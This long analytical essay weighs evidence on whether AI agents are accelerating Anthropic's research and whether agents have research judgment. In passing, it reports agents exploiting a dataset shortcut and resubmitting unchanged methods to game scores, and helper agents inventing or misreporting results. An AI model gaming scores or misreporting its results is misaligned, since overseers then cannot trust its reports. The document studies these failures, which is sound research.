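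The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with the model, gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The most recent of these, which METR calls Model 4, finished training in September or October. Outsiders can't test these models, so they can't verify some of the most important points on the chart.

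When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure could be the misleading one.

### A jump or a steeper slope

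Anthropic's Mythos Preview came two months after Claude Opus 4.6 but scored far higher. *Over eight months of progress in two* takes its title from that gap, which amounted to more than eight months' worth of progress. Measured over those two months alone, progress accelerated more than fourfold.

Mythos is a larger model family than Opus, so part of the gain could have been a one-off benefit of size. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, and a switch to a larger model adds 7 more. The models gain 22 points that year, which looks like a speedup of about 1.5 times, but the next year they gain 15 again. Fitting a line that can bend but not jump can make this one-off gain look like a lasting change of pace.

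In METR's data, the unreleased models' scores kept climbing quickly after the jump at Mythos. This counts against the argument, which one can make from the public models alone, that Mythos was a single step up and little else changed. However, dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

| Comparison | Acceleration |
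|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, with fewer recent models | 1.7 |
| dprkay's fit, after allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Full range across METR's alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |

All of these figures are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but the lowest is close to no acceleration. The 95% interval is narrower than the range in the last row because it covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data, and the choice of analysis adds a lot more.

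### A late start on reasoning models

Even if the doubling is real, AI may not have caused it. A better training method can give a similar boost, and developers found one in 2024, when they began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

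Anthropic may have got this boost later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company's trend has been fairly straight since its speedup. Agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so they need not have caused Anthropic's.

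This is hard to rule out with public data, because either explanation would account for the bend in the line. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the acceleration today. If METR is right and Anthropic's line has stayed nearly straight since the bend, the other causes must have faded at about the rate that AI's contribution grew. That could happen, since the gains from a new training method often shrink as developers use them up, but it would be something of a coincidence.

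OpenAI's record is another problem for the AI explanation. Its researchers also came to depend heavily on agents in 2026, yet nostalgebraist sees no second bend in OpenAI's line. It may be too early to tell, since any effect on research takes time to reach a finished model.

More data should help separate the explanations. Anthropic's pace should settle at the new level or fall back if the company was catching up on reasoning models, but keep rising as agents improve if they are the cause. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and lists this as one reason its estimate could be too low.

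### Separating AI from compute

More training compute makes models better, so faster growth in compute could have caused the acceleration. Growth at the old rate could not explain it, because the earlier trend already reflected that growth. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

If that is right, the pace of the rest of Anthropic's research must have more than doubled. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues in the last section imply that better algorithms used to add about 7 points a year to Epoch AI's index. The two indices may not use quite the same scale, but suppose better algorithms also supplied 7 of the 15 points a year in Anthropic's old pace. Growth in compute then supplied the other 8. With compute still supplying 8 of the current 29 points, better algorithms must now supply 21, three times as many as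 before.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5, with equal weights on each, even unlimited labour could only double research output while experiment compute stayed the same. A threefold increase would therefore mean that labour replaces compute more easily than that, or that Anthropic also had much more compute for experiments. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in this finding.

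Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have several causes besides AI. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that research methods, data and the organisation of the work can all change at the same time as the use of AI. METR guesses from interviews, surveys and internal data that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain.

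The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, so the overall effect is smaller than it may seem. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI's added contribution. AI therefore sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

### Whether benchmarks exaggerate the gain

Naam attributes the gap between benchmarks and real work partly to benchmarks favouring tasks whose results a computer can check. METR accepts that the index's focus on checkable tasks could make its estimate too high, so it limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But it has also seen evidence that the index sometimes understates the growth in models' real-world effects, so it isn't obvious whether the estimate is too high or too low.

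Scores can also rise because developers use more computing for each answer. A model that works on a problem for ten hours will usually do better than the same model working for one. If Anthropic gave its recent models much larger budgets than earlier ones, some of the acceleration would come from spending more to run the models. METR received figures on what agents spent on a sample of internal tasks, so it could judge the size of this effect better than outsiders could. The extra ability is still useful to a company that can afford the computing, but its growth may slow once budgets stop rising.

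### What employees report

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than the index shows. Their estimates have also risen quickly with each generation of models.

| Survey or poll | Reported uplift |
|---|---|
| Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | Median of 2, mean above 3 |
| 130 research staff, March 2026 | Median of about 4 |
| Users of Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 |
| Users of the most capable internal model, October 2026 | About 12 |

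The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a post quoted in *wunan's Shortform*. The last two rows come from The Indian Express, which reports that the October average was about 12, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The table doesn't track the same group of people over time.

METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls, and people put little effort into answering. Even a correct answer would measure uplift rather than acceleration.

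One difficulty is deciding what an uplift of 4 means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict test. Suppose Anthropic could give up all AI assistance and in return have every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. If AI really makes staff four times as productive, the company should be indifferent between this trade and keeping its AI. The writer thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. People who report an uplift of 4 may be thinking mainly of the tasks they give to agents.

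Still, an uplift of 12 could be accurate even if the pace of research has only doubled. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, the two have equal weights and compute is fixed, an uplift of 4 speeds up research 1.6 times and an uplift of 12 speeds it up about 1.8 times. Employees could then correctly report that their output had tripled since March while the company's research had barely sped up. This holds only if labour is a poor substitute for compute, and the calculation from training compute suggested otherwise.

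### When developers were wrong about their own speed

The best-known reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR published in 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, which shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. The tools dated from early 2025, before agents could do much of the work, so the trial is weak evidence of how fast developers are with today's tools.

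In contrast to METR's earlier data, its *Progress Report* (2026) found that later models sped developers up, but that the trial design had stopped working well. Some developers refused to take part, and in a survey reported by METR (2026), 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, so it probably underestimates the speedup.

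Agents have also made developers' effort harder to measure. A developer can now start an agent on a task and work on something else while it runs, so the time from start to finish no longer measures how much work she put in. METR has been looking for alternatives, such as analysing the records of agents' coding sessions.

Output is another possible measure. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated how much more productive a researcher must be if Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code. He concluded that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, and he got this result with every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

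A very large increase in code can produce a much smaller, but still substantial, increase in research. Suppose coding was once half of a researcher's work, and she now produces eight times as much code while her other work is unchanged. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, her research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding was only a third of her work, the factor is the cube root of 8, which is 2.

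Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is generous. If half of today's code is padding, the useful amount has grown only fourfold and the two estimates fall to 2 and 1.6, but it would take a lot of padding to bring them down to 1. His result and the later trial data suggest that the employees are right that they work faster, even if they overestimate how much.

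### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The concern is that models could suddenly gain dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR agreed but thought the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on an internal survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but other tests had since indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields.

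METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. A company that looks only for AI that can replace its researchers could miss a large speed-up that happens while those researchers still direct the work.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were reaching their limits and no longer registered improvements, according to Benzinga (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that publicly available models were also becoming harder to measure.

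METR also saw a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

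METR wrote that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This mildly worded criticism is serious because a reader of the public version could have concluded that Anthropic's acceleration was well below a factor of 2, when the company's own estimate was almost 2.

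METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Crossing it would mean that the next models could arrive sooner than Anthropic had planned for, not that a model is dangerous in itself.

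Anthropic's later estimates were also close to the threshold. In September its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7. By the time of its stock-market filing, the company thought it might meet the threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has. McCandlish has promised an analysis in which Anthropic is due to give its own answer.

Whether Anthropic's pace of progress has at least doubled may depend on what it is compared with. METR's main estimate, about 2x, compares today's pace with an earlier one. The August report instead compared research with AI to the same research without it. If AI caused only 80% of the doubling, that comparison gives about 1.7x, although the true figure is probably somewhat higher because AI was already helping a little before October 2025. Both figures are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic is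 above or below 2x.

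## Whether AI systems are acquiring research judgment

People were still choosing the directions of Anthropic's research when METR measured its pace. How long people keep that role, there and elsewhere, depends largely on whether AI systems acquire research judgment. This judgment combines several skills, and a model could be good at deciding what to try after a failed run but very bad at deciding what a laboratory should work on next year. Researchers have tested some of these skills much better than others.

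| Part of research judgment | How researchers have tested it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | They compared models' suggestions with researchers' moves at the same point in real work | Nobody carried out the models' suggestions |
| Proposing experiments | They had agents propose experiments or training methods, then ran them | People did not get the same chance to try, fail and try again |
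| Choosing problems | They compared agents' proposals with papers that people later published | Evidence that following an agent's choices leads to better research |
| Knowing when a result is wrong or an approach has failed | They graded finished projects and read the agents' logs | A test designed for this purpose |

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested the first of these skills on records of coding sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that temporarily led the session off track. It showed several Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had suggested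 the better step.

The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic had selected moments when the researchers went wrong, so this doesn't mean that Claude had better judgment than they did by April. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time on another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong.

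Suppose every move in a session is either a detour or a strong move, and Mythos Preview suggests a better move for 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves. Its suggestions would then be better than the researchers' moves more than half the time only if at least 68% of those moves were detours. Anthropic did not publish the actual share, but researchers who took detours that often would get very little done.

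Hindsight distorts both figures, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had worked out but nobody had tried the model's. This favours the model at detours, where its untested idea is compared with a known failure, and the researcher at strong moves, where the comparison is with a known success. A Claude judge might also prefer Claude's suggestions in general, although the 20% figure shows that any such preference is not overwhelming.

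The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. With only 129 moments, chance could move each figure by eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but may be much smaller than it looks. Newer models may also have become better at writing suggestions that a judge finds convincing.

A model can help a researcher before it outperforms her. If she asks Claude for a second opinion at every step, she can avoid some detours. But she still needs judgment to recognise which suggestions are better than her own plan.

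### Finding a method when people set the goal

The weak-to-strong project, in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap and people closed 23%, tested a longer chain of decisions. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model scored 80% after training on correct answers, closing 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and closing 97% would mean 79.4%. (These scores are invented.)

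*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares two of the researchers with nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents then worked in parallel for five days, and could invent new methods and submit answers for scoring without limit. The comparison therefore shows that agents can search very effectively for a better method, but it is not a fair test of their judgment against that of the two researchers.

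People did a lot of preparation besides choosing the problem and how to score it. They picked models small enough to train in under two hours, built the datasets, and removed patterns that the agents could have exploited, though the agents still found others. In the mathematics data, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let it score well without solving the research problem.

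The researchers also gave each agent a different starting direction. In a comparison run without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. The researchers' own judgment had limits too, since agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it raised the model's score by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly. Either way, predicting which results from small models will hold up in a large one is an important part of research judgment, and the agents got no practice at it from the way they were scored.

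A broader study in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten common faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score from a separate program, which disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

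For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after searching for 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' method was the best of roughly 150. The larger number of ideas could by itself explain this result. If any idea, from a person or an agent, had a 1% chance of being excellent, the researchers' four or so ideas per fault would give them about a 4% chance of at least one excellent idea, compared with 78% for 150 ideas.

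Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. The results were similar, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But people had already chosen the faults, the benchmarks and the rules. The agents could do without advice on method, and choosing a method for someone else's goal is execution. The result therefore supports the forecast of human-directed automation more than the forecast that human direction will soon end.

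The agents may also have needed less advice because they could read so much published work. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% built on the same published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared literature review, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 29%, though this was a single comparison.

Another experiment is closer to real AI development. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the unfinished model's score on a behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. People had again decided what the audit would measure.

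### Research questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was prepared for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate computing for experiments to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

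The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature reviews and found the opening hypotheses similar to their own. The agents also did all the engineering, from repairing crashed machines to running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

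The agents' judgment failed after the first disappointing results. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, mostly on small or artificial datasets, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then argued that the detector it was looking for could not exist, although it had 110 hours left.

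Both agents consulted AI reviewers throughout, and their main reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent, so a lack of resources is a poor explanation for the failure.

The study is limited to two questions, and the reviewers, who had already answered those questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report failure, which may have encouraged weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent found more realistic data but spent its whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

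These results are good evidence that strong agents in mid-2026 could do the engineering of a research project but lacked the judgment to complete it, and much weaker evidence about later models. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on questions like these. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, agents could contribute a great deal without being able to write a good conference paper.

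Agents can look better when another AI system grades their work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer gave papers by Claude Code an average score of 5.45. The same reviewer gave human papers an average of 5.34 when a major conference had rejected them and 5.59 when it had accepted them. By this measure, the agent's papers are about as good as typical human submissions, but the averages for accepted and rejected papers differ by only 0.25 points. I would therefore trust the original authors' verdicts more, despite the small sample.

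### Noticing that a result is wrong

The agents in the two rejected projects did catch some errors. When a new experiment in one project seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. The main agents also caught five cases in which their helper agents had invented or misreported results.

The agents were much worse at judging how much a correct result proved. A failed test on a small, hand-picked dataset is a real result, but it doesn't justify abandoning the hypothesis. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including this one. But they listed the most damaging flaws alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight.

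Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use AI reviews as a training signal. However, both papers under review deserved rejection, so the AI reviewers could have looked perceptive by rejecting everything. By contrast, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites work showing that language models are strongly biased towards approval when judging whether a research proposal is sound.

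Chasing a score can also discourage agents from checking a result. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. The researcher in the earlier example also repeated her experiment, but to find out whether her two-point gain was luck.

The errors that matter most may be ones that neither people nor agents notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so an automated programme could produce convincing work with the same hidden mistake throughout. This is an argument, not an experimental result. The argument probably applies less to capabilities research, where a bad training method should eventually produce a disappointing model.

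### Choosing among their own ideas

In October 2026 Kanke tested whether models could pick good experiments from their own proposals. He gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five cheap experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

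The auditors and two further AI judges of novelty rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. That is a good yield for experiments that cost a few dollars each, but only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in ways many researchers wouldn't have thought of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about two thirds of all the experiments of that more original kind.

The models' rankings were less impressive. The experiment a model ranked first was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first was the favourite about as often. Models tended to write down the obvious experiments first, and they gave high ranks to those likely to pass.

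The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether researchers would rank their own ideas any better. The models also knew that every experiment would run, which gave them less reason to rank carefully. Still, the result bears on whether agents can make up for poor judgment by running more experiments. A laboratory needs a good ranking when each experiment takes a week on thousands of chips, because it can't run every proposal as it could if each took minutes.

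### Choosing problems

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested problem choice on a larger scale. They gave agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers people published between January and August 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as closely as the papers matched one another.

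The agents matched people on problems and motivations far more often than on concrete approaches. This seems to conflict with the projects in which agents found excellent methods for a given problem, but those agents could probably do so because they could test hundreds of methods, while the agents here had to choose one without running anything. Agents may find good methods mainly by trying them, which would make compute even more important to a laboratory that relies on agents.

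Agreement with published papers is a questionable measure of research judgment, because it favors conventional ideas and a brilliant proposal might not match any paper. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals without telling them who had written each one. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, so most of those proposals were probably not neglected opportunities. The agents' proposals fell furthest short of people's on how likely the research was to succeed.

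Asking for more proposals helped, but even with groups of agents up to 17 times larger, results levelled off well below the human level. Models trained before 2026 also matched more human ideas than newer ones did. Either this kind of taste isn't improving along with other abilities, or the measure doesn't capture the improvement. The tested models include small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the study can't establish what the strongest models would do.

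### What people still supply at OpenAI

A manager could let agents make more decisions without waiting for any of these tests. OpenAI's figures on planning and interventions suggest that its researchers had not handed over many decisions by August 2026. Agents wrote very little high-level planning, and people stepped in during more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded.

A researcher might intervene to stop an agent from following a dead end, to provide a password, or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. Only the first reason clearly reflects a failure of the agent's judgment. OpenAI counted interventions with an automated classifier and did not publish a breakdown by cause. A falling share of corrections on tasks of the same difficulty would be better evidence of improving judgment than a rising success rate, since people may be supplying the judgment behind the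 successes.

Kanke cites a METR assessment from early 2026 that found no sign of agents setting the research agenda or deciding budgets at any of four frontier laboratories. This shows what the laboratories had delegated, but they may not have tested how well agents would make these decisions.

### Whether training can teach judgment

Some evidence supports Anthropic's argument that AI systems may acquire research taste the way they acquire other skills. Claude improved at choosing the next step within months, and Anthropic described no special training for this. The main objection is that judgment lacks the quick, checkable feedback that made models so good at coding and mathematics.

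Short experiments provide far more feedback than long research programmes. In the study of ten faults, training took about half an hour, so a thousand chips running continuously could train up to 48,000 models a day for scoring. A year-long research programme produces one result. It is hard to tell whether the programme succeeded because of good judgment or luck, and nobody finds out what the rejected alternatives would have achieved.

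Researchers are looking for substitutes that arrive sooner or already exist in large numbers:

- *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained models to judge and propose ideas from the research community's feedback. The trained model's proposals had higher estimated impact than those of the models it was compared with.
- Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, used citations as a noisy measure of a good idea and also reported higher estimated impact after training.
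- *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark. Small trained models did as well as frontier models or better.

These results suggest that judgment can be trained, at least to some degree. But the first two measured the estimated impact of ideas, so we don't know whether researchers who pursued those ideas would discover more. Citations also reward fashionable topics. The third has a more objective signal, but it has not yet shown that its forecasts help researchers choose better projects.

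Estimates of a research idea's value can be badly wrong when they are made before anyone does the work. In research that Kanke cites, experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. A model that learns to get high ratings from reviewers could therefore become very good at proposing research that sounds promising but produces nothing useful.

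Even if training gives models good judgment about half-hour experiments, they may not know when to abandon a month-long project. People transfer some of what they learn from small projects to large ones, and models might too. But the agents in the rejected projects could do nearly every individual task and still didn't know when to start over.

### A test that could settle the question

Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed research budget to divide among its own experiments and letting it change its plans after the first results. Human researchers would receive the same budget. This would be a better test than asking for a ranking, because a bad choice would use up money that the agent could have spent on something else.

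For a fair comparison, the same agents should carry out both sides' experiments, so that only the choice of experiments differs. The final score should also come from a test that neither side can run repeatedly, such as whether an improvement holds in a much larger model. Otherwise, the contest would mostly reward fast searching, as the earlier projects did.

If 30% of the researchers' choices pay off and 20% of the agents' do, the test would need about 290 independent experiments per side for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. This is practical if the experiments are as small as Kanke's, which took agents a median of 12 minutes to implement. If each experiment is a week-long project, perhaps only a large AI company could run the test. Nobody could run hundreds of year-long research programmes, so the largest decisions may never be tested directly.

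If agents matched experienced researchers on week-long projects in several fields, the claim that human direction will last because AI lacks judgment would be hard to defend. Sceptics could still point to the largest decisions, but those would be a small part of what researchers now do. If the next few generations of models kept getting better at execution but were still much worse than people at choosing projects, the comparison with jokes and riddles would look mistaken.

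## Whether 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000

As long as people keep choosing the direction of research, how much each person can direct limits what a company can do. Anthropic predicts that as today's models spread, a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000, because every employee will "sit atop a pyramid of agents". Under human-directed automation, it predicts the same company could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, so each person would do the work of 100 or 1,000 people.

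Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at any of these numbers. The lower prediction for human-directed automation is about eight times the highest average uplift its staff have reported (about 12-fold), and the upper one is more than 80 times that uplift. Some gap is expected, because Anthropic is describing better agents than its staff had. But three round powers of ten look more like order-of-magnitude guesses than calculated results.

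### What "the work of 10,000 people" means

A company of 10,000 people rarely gets 100 times as much done as a company of 100. If output is speed × headcount^*a*, then 100 people match 10,000 once they work 100^*a* times as fast. The exponent *a* is the same kind as in the comparison with AutomatedCorp.

| Exponent *a* | Speed needed to match 1,000 people | To match 10,000 | To match 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
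| 0.3 | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 25 times | 126 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The exponent *a* depends on the type of work. In a call centre it is close to 1, because 100 times as many people can answer about 100 times as many calls. In research it is probably lower, because large groups duplicate work. At 0.7, an organisation of 10,000 researchers achieves only as much as 631 people would if none of them got in each other's way. A lower exponent therefore makes Anthropic's claim easier to believe, because 100 people would have less output to match. Nobody seems to have measured *a* for a whole AI company, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

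The formula also assumes that agents make each person faster. If agents instead act as extra workers, they duplicate work as additional people would. To match a workforce of 10,000, each of the 100 people then needs the equivalent of 100 workers, whatever the exponent.

In an eight-hour day, a person directing the output of 100 workers has just under five minutes for each worker's output. With 1,000 workers, she has 29 seconds. In that day, 100 workers could complete 100 to 200 tasks that take four to eight hours each. If she had to intervene in half of them, about as often as people did at OpenAI, she would do so every five to ten minutes. A pyramid of agents could solve this if the agents at the top can supervise the ones below, which would require them to handle most of the interventions that people make now.

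### What developers deliver with agents

The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He would measure output by the number of pull requests merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code that colleagues can review before accepting it. The company did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools.

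He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months, and got a main estimate of 1.46 times. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave about 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these two methods understate a gain that grows with use.

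The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. Their pull requests got larger, and the number of new features grew at least as fast as the number of routine changes. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. Newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause of the difference. If it is, large established organisations would gain less than the average, because they tend to have a lot of old code.

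A pull request usually needs more work before it becomes part of a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption might have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

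| Measure | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

Anthropic's engineers now contribute more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, but this table is a good reason not to infer that the company as a whole produces 45 times as much. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline from row to row to the people at each later stage, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. With equal weights on the two, even unlimited AI output at one stage would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

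The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet. The data come from public projects and consumer apps, so they are weak evidence about software that companies build for themselves, which is most of what an AI laboratory writes.

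I would not treat either study's result as an upper limit. In April 2026, the developers in He and colleagues' study were spending an average of $856 a month on Claude Code. By August, the median OpenAI researcher would use up that amount in a day and a half. Most of the study's developers had also never directed anything like a pyramid of agents.

### One engineer and a million lines

The most impressive multiple comes from a single project. Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, co-founded Bun, a program for running JavaScript. In 2026 he had Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the procedure. Sumner set up four separate copies of the code, each with 16 agents working on it, and they rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. Every commit went through two reviews designed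 to find fault. None of the code compiled at first, so Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner recalls spending most of the 11 days monitoring the agents' work, reading the output for bugs, and having Claude change the procedure when something went wrong. He could trust the result largely because Bun already had a test suite with a million separate checks, which worked whatever language Bun was written in.

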